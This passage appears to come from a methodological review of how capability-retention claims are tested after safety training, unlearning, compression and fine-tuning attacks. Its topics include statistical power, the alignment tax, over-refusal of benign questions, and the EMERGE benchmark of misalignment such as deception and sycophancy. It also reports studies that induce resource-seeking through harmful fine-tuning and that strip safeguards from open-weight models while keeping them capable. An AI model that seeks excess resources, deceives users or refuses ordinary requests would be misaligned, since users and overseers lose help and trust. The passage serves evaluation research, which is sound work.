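A calculation can show that a check has enough items, but not that the software works. To test the software, the team needs to run it on models whose results it already knows. An unchanged model, run as though it were fine-tuned, should pass, and a deliberately weakened model should fail.

Kübler and colleagues reran Llama-3.1 8B Instruct on a full benchmark suite, using both the same setup and different software and hardware. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of results changed, but no run showed a significant drop, and all would pass with a margin of 0.2 points. A version compressed to 4-bit precision lost 1.73 points. The upper bound on that loss is about 2.1 points, so the compressed version would narrowly fail with a margin of two.

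*A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a study designed with controls. It used 220 prompts in five areas to test ways of making models faster or cheaper to run. Another language model rated each answer from 1 to 7, and Kaplan set a margin of 0.3 rating points in advance.

Besides running the unchanged model twice, Kaplan used strict speculative decoding as a control. A model that needs less compute proposes words, and the full model accepts or rejects them so that its output probabilities stay the same. Any loss of quality would therefore point to a fault in the software, and this control exposed two such faults during development. The deliberately weakened versions used early exit, which skips the model's later layers. The table compares each version of Qwen2.5-7B with the unchanged model.

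| Version | Change in rating | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model, second run against first | −0.05 | −0.18 to +0.08 | Equivalent |
| Strict speculative decoding | +0.05 | −0.06 to +0.16 | Equivalent |
| 4-bit weights | +0.01 | −0.10 to +0.12 | Equivalent |
| 3-bit weights | −0.70 | −0.85 to −0.55 | Worse |
| Early exit with regular correction | −1.07 | −1.26 to −0.87 | Worse |
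| Early exit without correction | −1.67 | −1.90 to −1.43 | Worse |

The controls behaved as they should, although the early-exit versions lost considerably more than the 0.59 and 1.05 points Kaplan predicted from earlier measurements. Kaplan attributes the difference to more random answers and harder problems. On Llama-3.1-8B, strict speculative decoding scored 0.14 points lower, with an interval from −0.27 to −0.01. This drop was within the margin but statistically significant, and Kaplan could not determine its cause.

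The controls also show where the check was too small. On the 40 hardest problems, two runs of unchanged Qwen differed by 0.33 points, with an interval from −0.72 to +0.07, so the check could not show equivalence even for an unchanged model. The test with 40 Chinese prompts was also too small to support one of the study's main conclusions. Kaplan describes the 4-bit model as indistinguishable from the original in both English and Chinese, at a resolution of 0.3 points, but the 90% interval for Chinese reached about −0.38, so equivalence in Chinese remained unproven.

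A second study, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026), applied the method to fine-tuned models. It measured changes in behaviour, such as whether a model seeks more resources than its task needs, not capability. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers. The comparison model received the same amount of training on correct answers, which separates the effect of the harmful answers from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

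Each of 40 model configurations answered the resource-seeking questions twice. The two sets of answers differed significantly for two configurations, the number expected by chance at the 5% level. Tests with known shares of harmful data then showed how sensitive the questions were to degradation. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, Qwen's rate of desired answers fell by 5 percentage points when 25% of the data was harmful, 15 at 50%, 30 at 75% and 43 at 100%. With 30 questions, each asked in six wordings, the smallest detectable change was about 3 to 11 points, depending on the model and settings.

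With reasoning, the model trained on 75% harmful answers seemed almost unaffected. It changed by no more than about three points either way, although Kaplan had not set a margin beforehand. Without reasoning, the change was 30 points for the same weights. A capability check could be just as misleading if users run the model with settings other than those tested.

The study also found a possible loss of capability. Even fine-tuning on correct advice made Qwen run out of space before answering at least once on 30% of the questions, while the original model almost never did. Kaplan asked again when this happened, which is reasonable in a study of disposition, but a capability check should count unfinished answers as failures, or at least report them. The unmodified model's scores also varied by up to three points between servers, which is more than many of the margins used to judge whether capability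 was retained.

Teams could adapt these controls by fine-tuning one copy of the base model on a known share of wrong answers and measuring how far its score drops on a full benchmark. The drop should be only slightly larger than the margin, because even a poor check will detect a severely degraded model. A single failure by the unchanged model does not prove that the check is faulty, since a check with 80% power would fail it one time in five. A pass does not prove that the check is large enough, because results usually change on fewer items for an unchanged model than for a fine-tuned one.

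### Repeating the fine-tuning

Results from one fine-tuned model can support a claim about that model, but a claim that the training method preserves capability needs results from several training runs, because runs differ in their random starting points and the order of their data.

Singh's compression experiment shows how large such variation can be. Singh compressed four models with both GPTQ and AWQ, methods that use a sample of text to decide how to store the weights. Singh repeated this with five samples, and the choice of sample changed which method scored higher in five of eight comparisons. For Llama-3.2-3B compressed with GPTQ, changing only the sample moved MMLU accuracy by up to 6.4 points.

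Fine-tuning results may be more stable across random seeds. In Kaplan's second study, two Qwen models trained only on harmful advice, each with a different seed, changed by 12.1 and 12.4 points with reasoning on. When 75% of the advice was harmful, the changes were 1.2 and 2.3 points. But each estimate was uncertain by several points, and two runs give little idea of how much the results can vary.

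Adding more test items cannot make up for too few runs. Suppose the true drop varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and a team observes an average drop of zero. With three runs, the upper bound on the method's average drop would be about 2.5 points, even if the team measured every model perfectly. With five runs, it would be about 1.4 points, low enough to pass with a two-point margin. All the runs should use settings that the team fixed beforehand, because picking the best run from a search would make the method look safer than it is.

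### What a report should state

Singh audited 16 published claims that compression had left a model's quality essentially unchanged. None gave a margin in advance, and none released the item-by-item results behind the claim. Of the 11 that reported enough to assess, ten had run enough items for a two-point margin by Singh's estimate, so better reporting would often take little extra testing. Singh recommends stating the margin, the result of the paired test at that margin, the changed-item rate and the number of items required, and releasing the item-level results. For safety-relevant fine-tuning, a useful report would state:

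- whether the claim concerns a benchmark score or a wider ability, and one model or a training method
- the retention margin, the reason for it, and when the team fixed it
- how many items the team ran, how it chose them, and how many the margin required
- the numbers of lost and gained items, with the drop and its upper bound, overall and for each group named in advance
- the prompts, reasoning settings and number of answers per item, and how the team scored refusals and unfinished answers
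- any rule for stopping early, and how many candidate models the team tried
- the number of fine-tuning runs and the spread of their results
- how the unchanged and deliberately weakened models performed
- where readers can download the results for every item

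## Claims that a safety intervention or an attack preserves capability

When a paper claims that a safety method or an attack preserves capability, the usual evidence is a benchmark score that hardly changed. The claim follows from that score only if four premises hold:

1. The fine-tuned model scores close to the base model.
2. The check was large enough to find a loss that matters.
3. The items represent the capability that the paper claims to have preserved.
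4. The scoring did not confuse refusals or faulty formatting with inability.

### What researchers mean by an alignment tax

The capability a model loses through safety training is called the alignment tax or safety tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* traces the first study of it to Askell and colleagues in 2021. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as the score before safety training minus the score after. *SAVeR²* (2026) applies the idea to reasoning and counts only losses, so a model whose reasoning improves has a tax of zero.

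When researchers apply the definition to measured scores, counting only losses can make noise look like lost capability. Suppose safety training changes whether the model answers correctly on 10% of 198 questions but leaves its true accuracy the same. The standard error of the drop is then 2.2 points, and the score falls in about half of such checks and rises in the other half. If every rise counts as zero, the average tax is about 0.9 points.

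Other papers use similar terms for a loss of helpfulness. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) defines safety cost as how much safety training reduces the usefulness of a model's answers to harmless requests. It compares each aligned model with an unaligned one, so weakness the model already had in a language does not count as a safety cost. A model could have a high safety cost and still do as well as before on a mathematics benchmark.

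*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique if it causes little loss of capability. It says its own technique, which adds synthetic text to the pretraining data, has a "marginal effect on general capabilities".

### Measured costs of refusal training

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models on 1,000 safety examples, using two datasets. DirectRefusal pairs harmful requests with a short fixed thought and a refusal, while SafeChain contains long reasoning. The table shows accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the share of 1,000 harmful requests that received a harmful answer.

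| Model | GPQA before | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain | Harmful answers before | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.6% | 35.4% | 51.5% | 60.4% | 0.8% | 30.8% |
| DeepSeek32B | 55.6% | 40.4% | 54.6% | 50.7% | 6.3% | 42.1% |
| LIMO32B | 49.5% | 34.9% | 41.4% | 29.5% | 1.2% | 30.5% |

DirectRefusal lowered GPQA accuracy by 15 to 23 points, more than noise could plausibly explain. Some of this loss may come from models that stopped reasoning, as in the reasoning-trace study. SafeChain generally lowered accuracy less but also removed less harm. On LIMO32B, it lowered accuracy by eight points without making the model safer.

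The smaller losses need more careful interpretation. SafeChain lowered s1.1-32B's average over three benchmarks by 7.1 points. One benchmark, AIME24, has only 30 problems but counts as much toward the average as MATH500, which has 500. The model solved three fewer AIME24 problems, which accounts for 3.3 of the 7.1 points. Even if it failed three problems it had previously solved and solved no new ones, the exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.25.

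MATH500 provides better evidence of a real loss. The model's correct answers fell from 458 to 437, a drop of 4.2 points. The paper's tables give no confidence intervals, but the drop is significant under the large-sample McNemar test whatever the item-by-item answers were. The model had only 42 wrong answers to begin with, so at most it could have gained 42 items and lost 63, and the drop would still be significant in that case.

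On DeepSeek32B, SafeChain lowered GPQA accuracy by 1.0 point, from 110 to 108 correct answers out of 198. Huang and colleagues describe this as a much slighter degradation. If 10% of the answers switched between right and wrong, the upper bound on the drop is 4.7 points, so the test cannot distinguish a negligible loss from one that many users would notice.

*STAR-1* (2025) fine-tuned reasoning models on about 1,000 safety examples and reports a "marginal decrease" of 1.1% to 3.0% across five reasoning benchmarks, including the 30-problem AIME 2024. If each model answered every problem once and 10% of results changed after fine-tuning, AIME would contribute about 72% of the noise in a simple average of the five scores. A 1.1-point drop in that average would not be statistically significant, while a 3.0-point drop would be just large enough. For the 3.0-point drop, the upper bound on the true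 drop would be about 5.2 points.

The training method may matter as much as the data. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) compared full fine-tuning with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Full fine-tuning made models safer but reduced their reasoning accuracy. LoRA made them about as safe and kept reasoning close to the original level. Performance fell slightly in some settings, such as two coding tasks for the 14-billion-parameter model, and rose in others.

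Researchers disagree about whether safety fine-tuning must reduce capability. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss that safety fine-tuning "will inevitably" cause. It cites work by Lin and colleagues in which training on human feedback weakened translation, reading comprehension and question answering. It also notes that remedies still leave a slight loss. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, notes that studies of the tax measure different things. It recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that a loss is unavoidable.

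The capability loss from safety fine-tuning seems to depend on the model and the training method. Training on SafeChain lowered GPQA scores by one to eight points across three models of the same size, and LoRA largely avoided a loss that full fine-tuning caused. Losses from some recipes therefore don't show that every recipe must reduce capability. But a claim that a recipe causes no loss needs a test that can rule out a small one, and 30 AIME problems are too few for that.

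### What the published checks could detect

Unlearning papers often use larger checks. In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write the training text for unlearning hazardous biology and computer-security knowledge. They used tinyMMLU's 100 items while choosing settings, then ran the three best settings on full MMLU. This is a sensible use of a small subset, because the reported MMLU score comes from the full benchmark. However, they used GSM8K and TriviaQA scores both to choose the settings and to report the result, which may slightly inflate those scores.

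Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, propose CLReg, an addition to existing unlearning methods that separates the model's representations of material to forget from those of material to keep. They compare an unlearned model with and without CLReg on 13 capability scores. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) uses MMLU to check for unintended forgetting and considers capability preserved if the score is at or above the original.

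The table shows the estimated smallest drop that each of seven checks could have detected with 80% power. The estimates assume that fine-tuning changes the result on 10% of items, that each model answers each item once, and that researchers compare the answers item by item. Where a paper names a benchmark but doesn't say how many items it used, the table uses the benchmark's standard size.

| Source | Items | Wording or rule | Smallest detectable drop |
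|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 30 AIME24, 198 GPQA, 500 MATH500 | "Degradation" | About 25 points on AIME24, 6.3 on GPQA, 3.9 on MATH500 |
| *STAR-1* | The same three sets, 164 HumanEval, about 12,000 MMLU-Pro | "Marginal decrease" | 3.8 points in the average |
| Zhu and colleagues | About 14,000 MMLU, with GSM8K and TriviaQA | Average percentage change | 0.7 points on MMLU, 7.3 on its 144 college biology items |
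| Tang and Khanna | 13 scores, from 164 HumanEval items to about 14,000 MMLU items | "Preserved", with all differences within 1.2 standard errors | 6.9 points on HumanEval, 0.7 on MMLU |
| *Learning What to Forget* | About 14,000 MMLU | Preserved if at or above the original score | 0.7 points |
| Hossain and colleagues | 560 MMLU-Pro | "Largely preserved" if the score falls by no more than a tenth | 3.7 points |
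| Domingues and colleagues | 500 ARC-Challenge, 200 GSM8K, 200 IFEval | Flag for a drop over 5 points | 3.2 points in the average |

The AIME24 figure comes from the exact test, which requires at least six changed items. The figure assumes that the model gets no new items right, since a drop that large cannot occur if only 10% of results change.

The other estimates depend on the 10% assumption. Among the compressed models that Singh studied, the middle half of comparisons had changed-item rates between 6.4% and 22.5%. The detectable drops would be about 20% smaller at the lower rate and about 50% larger at the higher rate. Typical rates also differed by benchmark, from 4.8% on GPQA to 14% on MMLU.

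Full MMLU has enough items to support a claim about MMLU performance to within about a point. *Learning What to Forget* requires a model to match its original score, which is a strict rule with that many items. A model that had truly lost one point would almost never pass, and an undamaged model would fail about half the time. The same rule would be lenient on 100 items, where a model that had lost three points would pass about one time in five.

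On HumanEval, Tang and Khanna's model with CLReg solved 68 of 164 problems, while the model without it solved 74. They report this 3.7-point drop as 0.67 standard errors, which implies a standard error of 5.5 points. That matches the formula for two independent samples, so the calculation ignored the fact that both models attempted the same problems. With this standard error, the upper bound on the drop is 12.7 points. If the models' results differed on 10% of the problems, a paired analysis would lower the bound to 7.7 points, which is still a large loss.

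On MMLU, the same approach gives an upper bound of about 0.6 points on the loss. The paper therefore provides strong evidence that adding CLReg preserved the knowledge MMLU tests, but weak evidence about programming. Tang and Khanna apply the same standard to gains as to losses. Although eight of the 13 scores improved, they describe capability as preserved, not improved.

These 13 comparisons do not include the model before unlearning, so both versions could have lost the same amount of capability. In another of Tang and Khanna's experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 52.6% on MMLU without CLReg and 52.2% with it after unlearning computer-security knowledge. The original model scored 58.1%. The two unlearned models are only 0.4 points apart, but both are at least 5.5 points below the original. Tang and Khanna took the original's score from an earlier release, so differences in testing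 might explain a little of the gap.

### Capability lost near the unlearned subject

Unlearning is supposed to damage one kind of knowledge, so the most informative questions are the ones closest to that knowledge. Zhu and colleagues therefore report college biology and college medicine separately when they unlearn hazardous biology. These subjects have 144 and 173 questions and together make up about 2% of MMLU. The table shows four results with training text selected by experts. RMU and RR are unlearning methods, and WMDP is a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge on which guessing scores 25%.

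| Model and method | WMDP biology, before and after | MMLU | College biology | College medicine | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, RMU | 67.5% to 30.9% | −2.7 points | −12.5 | −13.5 | −1.6 |
| Mistral-7B, RR | 67.5% to 28.0% | −0.2 | −3.2 | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| Llama3-8B, RMU | 71.0% to 27.8% | −4.1 | −1.6 | −5.8 | −8.9 |
| Llama3-8B, RR | 71.0% to 29.2% | −10.1 | −16.7 | −20.0 | −4.0 |

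With RMU, Mistral-7B lost 12 to 14 points in the two related subjects, but these losses lowered its MMLU average by only about 0.3 points. RR removed slightly more hazardous knowledge from the same model with much less damage. On Llama3-8B, however, RR harmed performance in biology and medicine far more than RMU did.

RMU also reduced Llama3-8B's accuracy on school mathematics by nearly nine points while barely affecting college biology. A check that covered only subjects close to the unlearned one would have missed the larger loss. Testing both nearby subjects and some distant skills is safest.

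The contrast is even clearer in the computer-security results. When Zhu and colleagues applied RR to Mistral-7B with text generated from a simple keyword, the overall MMLU score fell by 0.9 points, while the score on its computer-security subject fell by 14.3. Some of that loss may be unavoidable when removing knowledge useful for cyberattacks, but a student who wants to learn how encryption works would still notice it, and would not expect it after reading "general capabilities preserved".

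*RA²* (2026) tests for damage that depends on context. An unlearned model may answer an ordinary question correctly but fail when the same prompt mentions the forgotten subject. One test inserts content related to that subject into an MMLU question, and another places text from the hazardous field before the question. Both score only the answer to the harmless question. A large fall in accuracy would show a problem that neither ordinary MMLU nor a separate biology score can reveal.

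Knowledge questions can also miss a general breakdown in the model's writing. Gradient ascent trains a model to do worse on the text it should forget and does nothing to protect the model's usefulness. *Forgetting-MarI* (2025) reports that it can still beat every other method on MMLU. The same model had very high perplexity on Wikipedia text, meaning it predicted ordinary sentences badly.

For similar reasons, *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) keeps MMLU mainly for comparison with earlier work and does not recommend it as a measure of usefulness. It adds tests for repetitive output and for the quality of longer answers. It also asks 100 questions about related knowledge, each in seven wordings. The rewordings help detect a model that can handle only one phrasing, but 700 answers to 100 questions provide less evidence about the subject than answers to 700 different questions would.

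A check after one round of unlearning may not predict what happens after several. In Tang and Khanna's test with four successive requests to forget news articles, the model without CLReg started with a higher score on the knowledge it should have kept, 0.475 against 0.423. After the fourth request, its score had fallen to 0.298, while the model with CLReg scored 0.410.

### Refusals and format faults scored as errors

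A model's measured capability can depend on whether the benchmark lets it refuse. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) found that models answered many hazardous-knowledge questions correctly in multiple-choice form but refused them without the options. The paper concludes that multiple-choice scores measure whether a model can retrieve knowledge but leave its refusal behaviour largely untested.

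Refusals can bias a capability check in either direction. Suppose refusal training leaves a model's knowledge unchanged but makes it decline 4% of the test questions, all of which it would have answered correctly. Its accuracy might fall from 70% to 66% if the questions are open-ended, and stay at 70% if they are multiple-choice and it has to pick an option. A paper could truthfully report either result, but the first looks like lost knowledge and the second hides that users will get fewer answers.

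Reporting refusals separately from wrong answers avoids confusing refusal with lack of knowledge. If a model answers 330 of 500 items correctly, gets 145 wrong and refuses 25, its accuracy is 66% when refusals count as errors. If it had answered all the refused items correctly, its accuracy would have been 71%. Its actual knowledge probably lies between the two. Accuracy on answered items is 69.5%, but that figure can mislead if the model mostly refuses hard questions.

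*The Alignment Veto* (2025) offers evidence that models can refuse questions whose answers they still represent internally. It asked 26 models cultural questions about 16 countries. Instruction-tuned models refused 23.9% of sensitive questions and 12.4% of benign ones, a difference of 11.5 percentage points that the paper calls a safety tax. In some cases, a model refused even though the probabilities it gave to the possible answers matched human survey data. In two model families, the safety tax rose with each stage of post-training. It showed no clear relationship with model size.

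Some studies already test separately whether a safety method makes a model less capable or less willing to help. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) measures capability on seven benchmarks and then tests over-refusal on ordinary requests. A judge model sorts each response into helpful compliance, unhelpful compliance, partial refusal or full refusal.

Unlearning has a related problem, because a garbled answer can be counted as successful forgetting. Tang and Khanna's unlearned models refused none of the 400 questions about the forgotten material, but their answers often became garbled. At the default strength of CLReg, a classifier's average probability that the text was clean fell from 87% to 59%. Tang and Khanna point out that their forgetting score cannot detect this, since garbled text also fails to reproduce the forgotten answer. They recommend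 a weaker setting when the quality of these answers matters.

### The decomposed misalignment benchmark

Domingues and colleagues designed EMERGE, their November 2026 benchmark of eight kinds of misbehaviour, to separate misalignment from lost capability. For example, a model that has forgotten a fact may give a false answer that a judge counts as hallucination or deception.

They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets, most of which contained bad advice or wrong answers. Each of the 104 resulting models then faced up to 3,202 prompts from outside its training subject and gave ten answers to each. Two other language models judged the answers. If r is the share of misaligned answers, the shift for each behaviour is

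shift = (r after − r before) / (1 − r before)

A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means every scored answer became misaligned. For 12 of the datasets, the researchers also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers.

The capability check used 500 items from ARC-Challenge, a science benchmark, 200 from GSM8K and 200 from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions. The researchers averaged the changes in accuracy across the three benchmarks, leaving out any that overlapped with the training subject. They flagged a result as possibly confounded if capability fell by more than five points while misalignment rose. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets, including the change in the share of answers the judges considered coherent.

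| Model | Misalignment shift | Capability change | Change in coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 points | −23.0 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

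The flag is reasonably reliable for large losses. If 10% of results change, the standard error of the three-benchmark average is about 1.15 points for one fine-tuned model, so a model with no loss would almost never trigger the flag. A true loss of four points would trigger it about 19% of the time, and a loss of six points about 80% of the time. The check is weaker when training overlaps with the benchmarks. For the hallucination dataset, this leaves only IFEval's 200 items, which roughly doubles the standard error.

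The researchers report uncertainty more fully for behaviour than for capability. They calculated 95% bootstrap intervals for the misalignment shifts by resampling the prompts 300 times. They describe similar intervals for the capability changes, but their capability tables give only point estimates. They trained each model once on each dataset, so none of the intervals includes variation between training runs.

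Two models exceeded the five-point threshold for capability loss. Ministral-3-14B had both the largest capability loss and the largest misalignment shift, and the researchers acknowledge that part of its shift may reflect lost capability. Gemma-3-4B lost almost as much capability but had a much smaller shift, which suggests that a loss of this size does not by itself cause a misalignment shift as large as Ministral's.

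Across all the models, capability loss explained little of the apparent misalignment. The researchers examined the four behaviours for which judges compare answers with a reference, because forgotten facts could distort those results most. The correlation between the shift in behaviour and the change in capability was −0.27 for hallucination, −0.16 for deception, −0.07 for sycophancy and −0.04 for discrimination. Noise in the small capability check would weaken these correlations, so the true correlations may be somewhat stronger.

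The control models provide better evidence. Across these four behaviours, models trained on bad answers had an average misalignment shift of 0.261, compared with −0.023 for their controls. Their capability fell by an average of 1.4 points, while the controls' capability rose by 0.1. This 1.5-point difference in capability is unlikely to account for the 0.28 difference in misalignment. The averages are weaker evidence about an individual model such as Ministral, whose capability fell much further.

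The capability average also leaves out a 22.6-point drop in GSM8K accuracy caused by training on wrong mathematics answers. The researchers excluded that score because mathematics was the training subject. The average change is +0.2 points on the other two benchmarks, but would be −7.4 on all three. The exclusion makes sense for a study of unrelated behaviour, but the remaining average does not show that the model kept its general ability.

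Qwen3-8B's average capability score rose by one point while its share of coherent answers fell by more than 26. The capability tests covered multiple-choice science, short arithmetic problems and instruction following, and evidently did not detect whatever had gone wrong in the model's longer answers. The researchers excluded incoherent answers when they scored behaviour, so these answers did not directly inflate the misalignment figures. The remaining answers may still not represent what the model would say to a user.

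### Why the costs of error reverse for attacks

When a capability check misses a real loss, it understates how much a safety method harms the model's capabilities, or overstates how dangerous an attack is. Reporting a loss that didn't occur understates the danger of an attack.

Missing a capability loss favours the researchers in both kinds of paper, because it makes a safety method seem to do little damage and an attack look serious. But for anyone deciding whether to release an open-weight model, falsely reporting a loss may be the worse error, because it could make them think an attacker would end up with a useless model.

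The burden of proof should fall on whoever makes the claim. To show that an attacked model remains capable, researchers need an upper bound on the capability loss that is below their retention margin. To show that the attack ruins the model, they need a lower bound above that margin. For example, if accuracy on 560 items falls by five points and 10% of items switch between correct and incorrect, the 90% interval for the loss is 2.8 to 7.2 points. With a margin of 4.5 points, the check supports neither claim.

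In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues considered only attacked models whose MMLU-Pro score fell by no more than a tenth. They found that looser limits allowed higher harmfulness scores.

The precision of this rule depends on the model's starting score. For a model that starts at 45%, a tenth is 4.5 points, which is more than the 3.7 points that a 560-item test can reliably detect. For a model that starts at 18%, such as the hardened version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a tenth is 1.8 points, or about ten questions. If 10% of results changed at random, that model would fail the rule about 9% of the time without having lost any ability.

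Selection may also make the chosen models look slightly more capable than they are. For each model and attack, Hossain and colleagues kept the most harmful result that met the capability limit. A model that started at 45% and truly lost 5.5 points would still pass about 22% of the time. Because more harmful models also tended to lose more capability, the search may favour models that passed by luck. Testing only the 189 selected models on all of MMLU-Pro would take about 2.3 million answers, roughly half as many as the capability checks in the original search.

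Hossain and colleagues justify using MMLU-Pro alone by comparing it with four other benchmarks, which cover instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding. When the MMLU-Pro score fell by at least a tenth, each of the others did too in 79% to 89% of cases. This supports treating a drop in MMLU-Pro as a warning of wider damage. The reported figures do not show how often the other scores held up when MMLU-Pro did, which is the evidence needed to claim that capability survived.

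Refusals can also hide damage in attacked models. If the original model refuses some harmless benchmark questions, removing its safeguards may turn those refusals into correct answers. Suppose this raises its score by two points, but the attack also damages its reasoning enough to lower the score by two. The score does not change, so the model looks as capable as before. Counting the original model's refusals separately would show how much of the final score came from answering questions it had refused.
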